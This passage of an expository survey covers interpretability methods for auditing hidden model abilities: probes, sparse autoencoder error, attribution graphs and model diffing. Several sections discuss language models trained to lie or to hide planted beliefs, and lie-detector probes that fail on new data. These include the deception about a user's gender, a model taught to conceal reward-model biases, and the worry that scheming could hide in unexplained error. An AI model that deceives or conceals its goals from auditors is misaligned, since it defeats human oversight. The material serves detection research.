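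Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the role of the probe part of the definition of information. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but it is useless to someone who can't decrypt it. So they defined information relative to a class V of allowed predictors:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average prediction error, measured as −log p, that any predictor in V can reach given X. H_V(Y) is the lowest average error without X. In the example about cities, X is the activations and Y is whether the sentence is true. The usable information is 0 bits if V contains only linear probes and 1 bit if V also contains networks with a hidden layer.

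If the training data were adequate, a failed linear probe shows only that the representation at that layer and token contains little *linearly* usable information. If more flexible probes also fail, the problem is more likely to be in the representation itself. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) found such a case in DINOv3, a vision model. Linear probes and two kinds of nonlinear probe all read physical properties less accurately when the phenomenon in the image was intense.

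### Readable information that a model may not use

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. To test whether the Othello model used its representation of the board, Nanda and colleagues pushed its activations along the directions for "mine" and "yours" to flip a disc. They compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it, so the model uses these directions.

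They are only part of the explanation, though. From about the middle of the game, the model often had the legal moves right before the layer where the probes could read the whole board correctly. It may use simpler rules when few squares are empty. Part of an ability can therefore remain unexplained even when a probe and an intervention both succeed.

### Facts that a model doesn't express

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models encode facts that they don't express. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions each, on topics such as who someone is married to or which company made a product. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and the researchers added the correct answer to that model's answers if it was missing.

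The study measured knowledge as the fraction of answer pairs, one correct and one incorrect, in which the correct answer scored higher. The external scores came from the model's output probabilities, including the probability that it would call a proposed answer true. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on about 2,000 other questions.

One question asked who produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. Gemma's probability of generating each answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs, its probability of calling each answer true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

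The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four types of question. It beat the best one by an average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

This is good evidence of hidden knowledge because the comparison is between answers to the same question, so a probe that only detects hard questions would not help. However, much of the hidden knowledge was an ability to recognise correct answers that the model could not retrieve. Using the probe to choose among answers the model had produced raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and adding the correct answer to the list raised it to 32.0%.

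A probe may also respond to clues in the wording of an answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that when models write their own answers, a simple classifier using ten features of the visible text can match or beat probes on hidden states. It also reports results on a task designed without such clues, in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a proposed final position. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. On paths too long for the model to follow, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54, and the paper found essentially no hidden knowledge. The gap between probe and output can therefore be real, but it may be much smaller than tests without these controls suggest.

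### Answers that become readable before a model can give them

Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, looked for early signs of an ability during training. The model was a transformer with 30 million parameters that applies the same block of layers repeatedly. It answered questions about an invented world by following a chain of relations from one entity to another. Lam-Muir trained linear probes on questions that the model did not yet answer correctly, using its activations just before the answer. There were 40 possible answers:

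| Form of the questions | Probe on trained model | Probe on untrained model | Baseline from answer frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-like sentences | 5.6% | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| Symbols | 10.2% | 4.6% | 4.6% |

The result for symbols is fairly convincing, since the probe was right more than twice as often as either baseline. The result for sentences is weak, because the probe beat the answer-frequency baseline by less than a percentage point and got 24 of the 40 answers wrong every time. Lam-Muir warns that neither result shows that the model had already worked out the answer or that it used the information.

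Lam-Muir also wanted to track the signal over the course of training but could not, because questions no longer qualified for the test once the model learned to answer them. The set of questions kept changing, so a rise or fall in the signal could have come from the new mix of questions as easily as from a change in the model. An auditor who follows a suspected ability through training needs a fixed set of questions.

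### Which mismatch is the stronger sign?

A probe that outperforms the model is the stronger sign of a hidden competence. When the model succeeds and the probe fails, the ability is already visible, and the only thing missing is an explanation of how the model represents it. (The addition example was different, because there the surrogate's failure revealed that the model could do more than the tester thought.)

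Gekhman and colleagues' result deserves more weight than Lam-Muir's because the effect was larger and selecting answers with the probe made the models slightly more accurate, but it is still only a reason to investigate further. An auditor who finds a similar gap should try to elicit the ability with different prompts or some fine-tuning. The competence is real if the model then answers new questions correctly without seeing the answers first. If nothing works, the activations may contain only fragments of the answer.

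### Deception probes that fail on new data

Researchers have also trained probes to detect lies, and these often fail outside their training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A false answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model said as an ordinary assistant.

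On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes initially did well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the characters, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another's from 0.90 to 0.33. Only two of the probes that had done well kept about the same AUROC.

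In another test, the researchers told the model to put its answer in square brackets, then supplied either a correct answer in round brackets or a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the probes did worse than chance, and several had AUROCs below 0.1. Many of the probes were apparently detecting obedience to instructions rather than honesty.

von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new linear probe on data that included models following an instruction to answer wrongly. On the characters, its AUROC was 0.98 both before and after they made the prompts the same. It was just as linear as the older probes, so nonlinear encoding can't explain their failure. The information was available in linear form, and the older training data had taught the probes to look for something else. The new probe may have weaknesses of its own that these tests did not cover.

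Failures are harder to interpret on models that researchers have trained to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 such models. One kind wrote in its reasoning that the user was female, then denied knowing the user's gender. One established probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on models prompted to lie, but only 0.52 on the trained ones. For a new probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?", the figures were 0.81 and 0.65.

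AUROC fell less, to 0.75 for both probes. Since AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for calling something a lie, part of the drop in balanced accuracy probably came from badly placed thresholds. The established probe also did poorly when researchers used prompts to produce the same deception about gender, so training alone doesn't explain its failure. The new probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training the model to lie weakened the signal this probe relied on.

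A low score from a linear probe doesn't show that a model has no internal record of its lies, or that it is hiding one. The labels that mark its statements as lies may be wrong. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence of such contrary beliefs in seven earlier families of models used to test lie detectors. If one of those models has learned the false statement as true, a probe that detects no lie is correct.

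## What is in the activations that sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct?

A probe can only find a property that a researcher has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, because it learns its dictionary of directions from the activations themselves. If x is an activation vector and Sae(x) is the SAE's reconstruction of it, the residual, or reconstruction error, is

e(x) = x − Sae(x)

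An ability that depends on directions missing from the dictionary would probably leave traces in this error.

### Measuring the error's effect on the model

To find out how much the error matters, researchers splice Sae(x) into the model in place of x at one layer. They compare the model's loss (its average −log p for the correct next token) with and without the replacement. The usual score is the share of the loss recovered:

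(L_removed − L_spliced) / (L_removed − L_original)

L_removed is the loss when researchers replace the activation with either zero or its average. Suppose the original loss is 2.0 and the spliced loss is 2.3. If using zero raises the loss to 12, the score is 97%. If using the average raises the loss only to 5, the same SAE scores 90%. Published studies use both baselines, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, so their scores are not directly comparable.

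*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (Anders and Bloom, 2024) lists several possible reasons for the lost performance. Researchers may be training SAEs badly, or allowing too few active directions per token. Part of the signal may be dense, meaning that it doesn't break down into a few directions at a time. Or the assumptions behind SAEs may be wrong.

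### How predictable the error is

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict an SAE's reconstruction error from the activation x alone. They used published SAEs for two sizes of Gemma 2 and for Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. They fitted each predictor to 150,000 of these activations and tested it on the rest.

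A linear probe on the activation explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the squared length of the error. A linear map from the activation to the whole error vector explained between 15% and 72%, and explained less for SAEs that had larger dictionaries or used more directions per token. In the later layers, simpler predictors such as the token's identity, the activation's length or the model's loss predicted the error's length much less well than the probe did, so rare words and hard predictions don't fully account for large errors.

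Small and large SAEs had their largest errors on the same tokens. Multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a constant predicted a larger SAE's error well. An auditor could therefore save compute by using a small SAE to find the tokens that a large one would reconstruct badly.

It may seem odd that anyone can predict an error from the input with a linear map. But suppose the dictionary has no direction for chemical formulas, and that this direction is at right angles to all the others. The error then contains the whole component of x in that direction, which a linear map can compute exactly. (SAEs also tend to make their reconstructions too short, by about 10% for Gemma, but this explains only part of the result. If it were the whole explanation, the predicted error would point in the same direction as x, and the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.)

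### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues split the error into two parts:

e(x) = Bx + n(x)

The linear error, Bx, is the best linear prediction of the SAE's error, and the nonlinear error, n(x), is the remainder. An SAE can produce nonlinear error even for a direction it has learned. Suppose it omits a feature when the feature's strength is below 1 and reconstructs it perfectly above that. For strengths of 0.5, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.5, the errors are 0.5, 0.9, 0 and 0, and no linear function of the strength fits them.

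Their explanation is that the whole error has three sources:

e(x) = missing features + dense structure + introduced error

Dense structure could be noise, or something like the magnitude-based codes in recurrent networks. Introduced error arises when the SAE gets the strengths or directions of known features wrong. Engels and colleagues think the linear error is mostly missing features and dense structure, while the nonlinear error is mostly introduced. If so, an auditor should look for hidden abilities in the linear part, because the SAE itself introduces much of the nonlinear part.

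The evidence for this is suggestive. The researchers took an SAE whose error split into linear and nonlinear parts of about equal size, and trained a new SAE on each part. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained in the linear part and 59% in the nonlinear part. Features from the linear part were also about 5 percentage points more interpretable, measured by how well a language model could use a written description of a feature to predict when it would be active. Both differences are in the expected direction but small.

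Comparing dictionary sizes gives clearer evidence. In the middle layers, larger dictionaries had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error, as we would expect if the extra directions were capturing missing features. If this trend continues, larger dictionaries alone will never eliminate the error. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew.

When the researchers kept the dictionary fixed but used a slower, better method to choose the active directions on each input, total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, while the nonlinear part hardly changed. The nonlinear part should have shrunk if it came mainly from choosing the wrong strengths. It could still come from dictionary directions that are slightly wrong, which no method of choosing among them can fix.

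Splicing either part of the error into the model along with the reconstruction recovered roughly as much of the lost performance as that part's size would suggest, with perhaps a little extra for the linear part. So leaving out either part hurts the model's predictions, even the part that probably contains fewer missing features. A drop in performance after splicing in the reconstruction alone is therefore weak evidence of a missing ability, since distorting known features also causes a drop.

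### Which features stay in the error

SAEs tend to learn common features first. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most common. If real activations are similar, an ability that the model rarely uses is much more likely to be missing from the SAE's dictionary than one it uses often.

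The choice of training text also matters. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error, and less of it was linear. The general SAEs left out linear structure that a dictionary could have represented, probably because they also had to use their capacity for other subjects.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives mathematical conditions under which the best possible dictionary can leave a feature in the error. One condition is that the feature varies widely while each of the dictionary's features is off, so a feature that appears only alongside one in the dictionary can't stay in the error. For example, if "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, a dictionary feature for dogs will absorb the direction for labradors. A specialised skill that always accompanies a common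 one could be hard to find because it would be mixed into a familiar feature.

The same paper applied its mathematics to SAEs trained on web text and found that they missed useful structure in code. The clearest cases involved whitespace, which is mostly formatting in prose but determines which commands belong together in languages such as Python. This is a fairly concrete example of useful information in the error, though the paper does not show which coding abilities depend on it.

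### Are the errors unusually harmful?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors were "pathological". Replacing an activation x in GPT-2 with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving x the same distance in a random direction. This seemed to show that SAEs were systematically losing something important.

The comparison with random changes was probably unfair to the SAEs. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. If nearly all the variation were in 50 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, a random change would have, on average, only 50/768, or about 7%, of its squared length in those 50 dimensions. The rest would be in directions where activations barely vary, and the model may hardly respond to changes there.

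*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated the comparison with better baselines, on about 2 million tokens. One baseline moved x in the direction of the difference between two other real activations. Another used the difference between two random vectors with the same averages and correlations as real activations. Both changed the predictions by about as much as the SAE errors did. The match was very close in layer 6, but the results varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim could not explain why.

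They also found a fault in an earlier baseline by Heimersheim, which moved x towards another activation. That direction includes −x, so the move partly erases the original activation, and this erasure accounted for much of the effect. Either kind of bad baseline could mislead an auditor about whether a residual is important.

On balance, SAE errors don't seem unusually harmful for their size. They affect the model about as much as a realistic change in its activations, though far more than isotropic noise does. We would expect this if the errors contained real features, but also if the SAE had got the strengths of known features wrong.

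However, an error's length can be a poor guide to its effect. Some SAEs are trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation, and their errors can be long but do little damage. When Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along these errors, the predictions changed little up to a distance of about 50, then changed sharply. For comparison, two real activations in that layer are about 82 apart on average. An auditor looking for the most important errors should rank them by their effect on the output as well as their length.

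### Error nodes in attribution graphs

A related method tries to explain the calculations between activations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) replaced the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) of two language models with cross-layer transcoders. MLPs are the parts of a transformer that process each token separately, between the attention steps. A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to predict the MLPs' outputs from their inputs. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature at one layer can contribute to every later MLP output.

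| Model | Transcoder features | Reconstruction error | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 18-layer transformer | 10 million | 11.5% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 21.7% | 235 |

When these features replaced its MLPs, the 18-layer model kept the same top choice for the next token on 50% of prompts. This was a fairly hard test, because Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence.

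Researchers studying a particular prompt add the exact reconstruction error back in at each layer, so the altered model gives the same output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that this works only for that prompt, because the errors are different for every other input.

An attribution graph shows how tokens, features and reconstruction errors influence one another and the output. An error node has arrows going out but none coming in, so the graph shows what the error affects, but not where it came from or what it means.

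Small errors can add up along a chain. Suppose a feature supplies 80% of the influence on the output and an error node supplies the other 20%. The feature gets half its input from the prompt and half from a second error node. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt, here 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The completeness score averages the explained share of each node's input, weighted by the node's influence. Here it is higher, at (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8, or about 0.67.

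In one of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs, the replacement score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output began at error nodes. The completeness score was 0.80. A graph for the same prompt that used a separate transcoder for each layer had a similar completeness score (0.78) but a replacement score of only 0.37. Using more features also improved the average scores, with diminishing returns.

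Error nodes sometimes hide nearly everything an auditor would want to know about how a model handled a request. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for a program that steals passwords, using scrambled spelling and random capitals. The model refused, but the researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The likely cause is that the transcoder was trained on little text of this kind.

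Error nodes also don't mark everything that the graph leaves out. The method takes attention patterns as given. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature on the tokens after "(B)", but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. The missing step involved attention, so it did not appear as an error.

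Work in 2026 has mostly avoided the problem. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces only the differences between a base model and a version trained to reason. It avoids error nodes by explaining a response generated with the adapter. Explaining the reasoning model's own response would bring them back. Shi and colleagues (September 2026) still list causally important error nodes among the typical problems of this approach. Engels and colleagues had suggested interpreting part of the error by predicting it from SAE outputs earlier in the model, but in their test this explained at most about 10% of the error.

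### How much performance must an explanation recover?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that errors of this size are a serious problem. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue from 2023, he argued that most of a language model's performance comes from simple patterns, such as grammar and common phrases, which much smaller models also learn. By his rough estimate, an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98% of its performance would be no better than GPT-3.5. (The baseline was a model that predicts from the frequencies of single words or word pairs.) An explanation that recovered 90% might cover only abilities that nobody is worried about, and the missing 10% could include scheming.

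For example, in the invented figures from earlier, the SAE recovered 97% of the loss, but the spliced model's loss was 2.3 instead of 2.0. If a model a tenth of the size also has a loss of 2.3, everything that made the larger model better might be in the missing 3%.

A critic in the dialogue applied the same reasoning to a single neuron that is active on French text. Models have several such neurons, and they probably don't all do the same job. The critic expected that if researchers predicted the neuron's activity from the description "French text" and subtracted the prediction from its actual activity, the residual would contain much of what makes the neuron useful.

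Neel Nanda called Greenblatt's point compelling but defended the field on three grounds. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 may come from a few crucial places where only GPT-4 is right, so researchers could study those places without explaining everything. Clumsy experiments may also cause some of the lost performance, because replacing one part of a model gives the later parts inputs they have never seen, which can hurt performance even if the explanation is good. And a partial explanation can be useful for other purposes, though Nanda agreed that proving a model safe by listing all its features would require explaining something like 99.9% of it.

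Greenblatt replied to the first point that the important parts may be impossible to understand without the rest. But he suggested a test using programming problems of which GPT-4 solves 50% and GPT-3.5 solves 20%. An explanation that solved 40% would have captured most of the difference, though he expected reaching that score to be very hard.

One commenter said researchers should keep investigating the residual until they had explained 99%, as scientists do elsewhere. Another answered that people had tried this, but the explanation stopped being sparse because it had to include a large fraction of the model.

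Greenblatt is right that a high score can't rule out an important ability in the error, but the argument doesn't show that there is one. Engels and colleagues' results partly support Nanda's second reply, since the nonlinear error accounted for a proportionate share of the lost performance and may be largely distortion introduced by the SAE. A model whose known features are all slightly wrong could lose as much performance as one that has lost a whole ability.

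### Has anyone found an ability in the error?

None of these studies reports a specific ability or objective in SAE error. Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on the error and scored the resulting features for interpretability, but did not identify a skill that the original dictionary had missed. The whitespace result and the scrambled request are the closest examples. The model may have refused the scrambled request because it deciphered the words or because scrambled text is itself suspicious.

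Models trained on board games are better for studying this, because researchers know what the model should represent. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on a model trained on chess moves, in which Karvonen and colleagues measured how well single SAE features could identify facts about the board, such as which piece is on a given square. The best SAEs scored 0.48, compared with 0.98 for linear probes on the original activations. SAEs trained on a randomised version of the model scored only 0.11, so those trained on the original model had learned something about the board.

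The gap between 0.48 and 0.98 does not prove that the missing facts are in the error, because the SAE may have kept them but spread each one over several features. Combining features to rebuild the board raised the score to 0.85, which suggests that this was at least partly true.

To settle the question, a researcher could train one set of probes on the SAE's reconstruction, Sae(x), and another on its error, e(x). If the probes can read a fact from the error but not from the reconstruction, the SAE has left it out. The researcher could then replace the model's activations with the reconstruction, see whether the model starts to make illegal moves, and add back only the part of the error that the probe reads. If the model makes legal moves again, the error contains information it needs to do so. The same test would work on a language model if an auditor already suspected a particular ability.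 Otherwise, the auditor would have to train a new SAE on the linear error, look for features that suggest an unfamiliar skill, and test the model on tasks that require it.

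## Can comparing two models show what training added?

A sparse autoencoder's error mixes missing features with the autoencoder's own mistakes. Model diffing avoids much of this problem by using an earlier version of the model as the surrogate. That version has the same architecture, so it doesn't lack capacity, and it doesn't need to be fitted.

The drawback of using the earlier version as a baseline is that it explains nothing. Subtracting it removes everything it does, including what no one understands. The residual also contains all the accidental effects of the fine-tuning, mixed with the intended ones.

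Most of the evidence comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known unusual behaviour so they can test whether a method finds it.

### Subtracting the predictions

Before a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, it gives each token a raw score, or logit. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare these scores before and after fine-tuning. For a token v in a context x, the gain is

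Δ_v(x) = ℓ_v,after(x) − ℓ_v,before(x)

With the settings they recommend, the method works like this:

1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts.
2. In each context, list the 100 tokens with the largest gains.
3. Count how many of these lists each token appears in.
4. Keep the 100 most frequent tokens.

Suppose a text begins "The committee will meet on". Fine-tuning raises the score for "Tuesday" from 9.0 to 9.1 and the score for "chocolate" from −2.0 to −0.5. Neither model would output "chocolate" here, but its score rose by 1.5 points and the score for "Tuesday" by only 0.1, so "chocolate" is much more likely to make the list. A single gain like this could be an accident, but if "chocolate" makes the list in thousands of unrelated contexts, the fine-tuning probably had something to do with chocolate.

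Something like this happened with a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to believe in 52 invented biases of reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where it makes no sense. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs, but "chocolate" still appeared in 12.5% of the lists, and "Kotlin", a programming language from another of the biases, appeared in 14.9%. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 would appear in 0.1% of the lists by chance. Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases without asking the model anything about them.

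That figure is a little high, because they already had the list of biases. For example, they matched the token "math" to a supposed preference for reassuring users that maths can be difficult. An auditor could hardly have guessed that preference from the token. The top tokens also included digits and words like "for" and "in". The results also depend on the choice of text. Multilingual text produced many words for colours, which match a bias about answers in Spanish, and school maths problems produced "odds", which matches a bias about probabilities.

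Counting produces a single list even if the fine-tuning had several aims. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues put the gains into a table **M** with a row for each context and a column for each token, keeping only the largest gains in each row. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones with no negative entries:

**M** ≈ **WH**

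Each row of **H** is a topic, meaning a set of tokens that tend to gain together, and **W** gives the strength of each topic in each context. The test used a model trained on false claims about cake baking and about comments in computer code. One of the five topics was professional baking, in both English and Chinese, and another was mostly coding. A third was almost entirely word fragments in capitals, which came from the training documents' headings.

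### Exaggerating the difference

Diff Mining doesn't generate any text. A method from the research company Goodfire does, by sampling from exaggerated scores. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) gives the formula as

ℓ_amplified = ℓ_after + α(ℓ_after − ℓ_before)

where α sets the amount of exaggeration. Suppose a model is choosing between a harmful word and a harmless one, and fine-tuning raises the log-odds of the harmful word from −12 to −9. Its probability rises from about 0.0006% to 0.012%, which is still too low for most tests to catch. With α = 1, the amplified log-odds are −6 and the probability is about 0.25%.

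Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and then asked it what to do about an exasperating husband. About 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful, compared with about 1 in 30 with α = 0.3.

In another test, a model 5% of the way through reinforcement learning refused a mildly harmful request in all 50,000 attempts. The amplified version complied 1 time in 25, and the model at the end of training complied 1 time in 100. Amplification predicted the change correctly but overstated its size. Goodfire therefore recommends the method for detecting behaviours, not for measuring how common they are.

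Amplification can also miss changes that Diff Mining would detect. Kocher and colleagues point out that if a relevant token is far down the ranking, an α large enough to make the model produce it may turn the rest of the output into nonsense.

In *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026), Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues used almost the same formula to recover what a model had been trained on. They left out the markers that normally frame a chat and had the model generate text from an opening such as "The" or from nothing at all. They tested 20 models, each trained on documents containing a set of false facts. For 16, the results averaged at least 4 on a five-point scale, where a 4 requires at least two exact details, such as names or numbers.

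The method also recovered a detail that nobody had meant to plant, a fictional expert named Dr. Elena Rodriguez. She kept appearing in the output, as a baking researcher in one model and an expert on Roman concrete in another. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her and reused her across unrelated subjects. She appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents in four of the five training sets. In the baking set, she appeared in only 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the amplified output, so an auditor can't infer from a prominent difference between models that its source was common in the training data.

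### Subtracting the activations

An auditor with access to the models' insides can subtract activations instead. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran each pair of models on 10,000 web texts and averaged the difference at a middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens:

δ_j = average of [h_j,after − h_j,before]

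They interpreted δ by translating it into the tokens it most resembles and by steering, which means adding a multiple of a vector to a model's activations while it writes. When they steered a model trained to love cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 model organisms had been fine-tuned on. With five chances to question the models, it identified the broad subject for 91% of them. The best agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 chances.

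To test whether the models used δ, Minder and colleagues replaced each fine-tuned model's activations along that direction with those of the base model, the version before fine-tuning. This made all three models they tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, but it made two of them better at predicting ordinary text. The result suggests that the direction is a kind of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can reduce its loss by always predicting cake. Such a direction reveals the subject of the training but is not a skill.

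The signal weakens when the training data are less uniform. Kocher and colleagues compared their method, Diff Mining, with this one on a model trained on false facts about baking, with between zero and two parts ordinary text mixed in for each part baking text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent that used its results described the training better. This is probably because an average activation difference depends on one strong, constant signal, while Diff Mining can add up small gains by tokens that the model would almost never produce.

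### Crosscoders

An average difference is one vector, so it can't separate several changes. A crosscoder can, because it learns a single dictionary of features for both models. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, describe the standard design. Let *a* and *b* be the two models' activations on the same token. The crosscoder encodes them together into one list of feature strengths, z, and reconstructs each from it:

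*â* = W_before z

*b̂* = W_after z

Every feature therefore has one direction in the earlier model and another in the later one. If their lengths are d_before and d_after, the later model's share of the feature is

R = d_after / (d_before + d_after)

A feature with a length of 0.1 in the earlier model and 0.9 in the later one has a share of 0.9, so it belongs mostly to the later model. A share near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally.

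Standard crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. They can use only a limited number of features per token, so training usually favors common features that reduce the error for both models over rare features that help with only one. Conversely, Shi and colleagues warn that features can appear exclusive to one model partly because of how the crosscoder was trained. A feature may also look new only because the dictionary wasn't trained on text like the fine-tuning data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes separating these causes by adapting a sparse autoencoder in stages, changing the text and the model separately before changing both.

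Delta-Crosscoder adds a term to the loss that rewards the dictionary for predicting the difference itself:

‖(*b* − *a*) − (W_after − W_before) z_Δ‖²

Here z_Δ contains only the 80% of features that Kassem and colleagues set aside for differences. The other 20% help to reconstruct the activations but can't contribute to this term. (A simpler design, which *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares with the crosscoder, trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder directly on *b* − *a*.)

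Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms. For each one, they took the three features with the highest shares, steered the model with them, and read the texts that activated them most. They found a feature that controlled the planted behaviour in each of the ten models, compared with six models for the next best crosscoder. Steering the baking model made it mention oven temperatures in answers to unrelated questions. The weakest result was for a model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. Steering changed its answers about its favourite animal but hardly affected its answers to general questions.

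To check for false discoveries, they also applied the method to two identical copies of Llama. Every feature's share was between 0.492 and 0.506, so nothing stood out. This test is easy to pass because identical models have identical activations. A model fine-tuned on ordinary, varied text would be a better control because it would show how often harmless training produces a feature that looks important.

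### Comparing unrelated models

New models often have no close predecessor. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) therefore compares models from different companies. Its crosscoder reserves 5% of its features for each model and prevents those features from contributing to the other model's reconstruction.

Comparing Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1 8B revealed a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. A second comparison revealed another feature for agreement with the party in a DeepSeek model, and a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. The researchers had expected the political features from earlier work, but not the copyright one. When they increased the copyright feature, GPT-OSS refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

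They checked the two main political features by steering both models on 30 prompts. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. The crosscoder might just have lacked a direction for the other model, so they also trained a separate linear map between the models' activations and used it to translate the features. The translated features didn't produce the same behaviour either.

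Most of the supposedly exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and some findings varied with the random seed. The party feature in Qwen appeared in all three training runs, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to generate leads. They also stress that an exclusive feature doesn't imply an exclusive concept, because Llama may have the same concept of the party's positions but represent it differently.

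### Comparing the answers alone

Outside auditors often have only the models' answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected two models' answers to 1,000 real users' prompts and asked a language model to describe the differences. This worked about as well as a more complicated method that passes the answers through a sparse autoencoder. Both methods detected that the newer of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables. A manual check found that the proportion of answers containing a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

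Both methods failed on a version of Gemma trained to assume that the user is female, because the assumption never appeared in its answers. The differences they found instead were real side effects of the training. The fine-tuned model's answers were shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive.

### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Side effects like these are part of the main objection to this evidence. Researchers usually make a model organism by training a finished model on a large amount of text about one thing, which may leave much clearer traces than ordinary training does. Minder and colleagues raised this objection to their own results. They found few traces or none when they applied their method to the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. But their agent still identified the narrow subject when they compared a base model with a chat model that had also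 received narrow training, even though the difference between those models included all of the chat training.

Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces. One unrelated document for every ten on the planted subject weakened them substantially, and with equal amounts the agents could do little more than name the general subject. But Llama also learned the planted facts less well, so the traces may have weakened partly because it had learned less.

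In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any discussion of the military, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirk with activation oracles, language models that describe activations in words. In eight comparisons, adding an equal amount of unrelated data lowered the oracles' accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. Adding unrelated data is therefore not, on its own, a reliable way to make a model organism more realistic.

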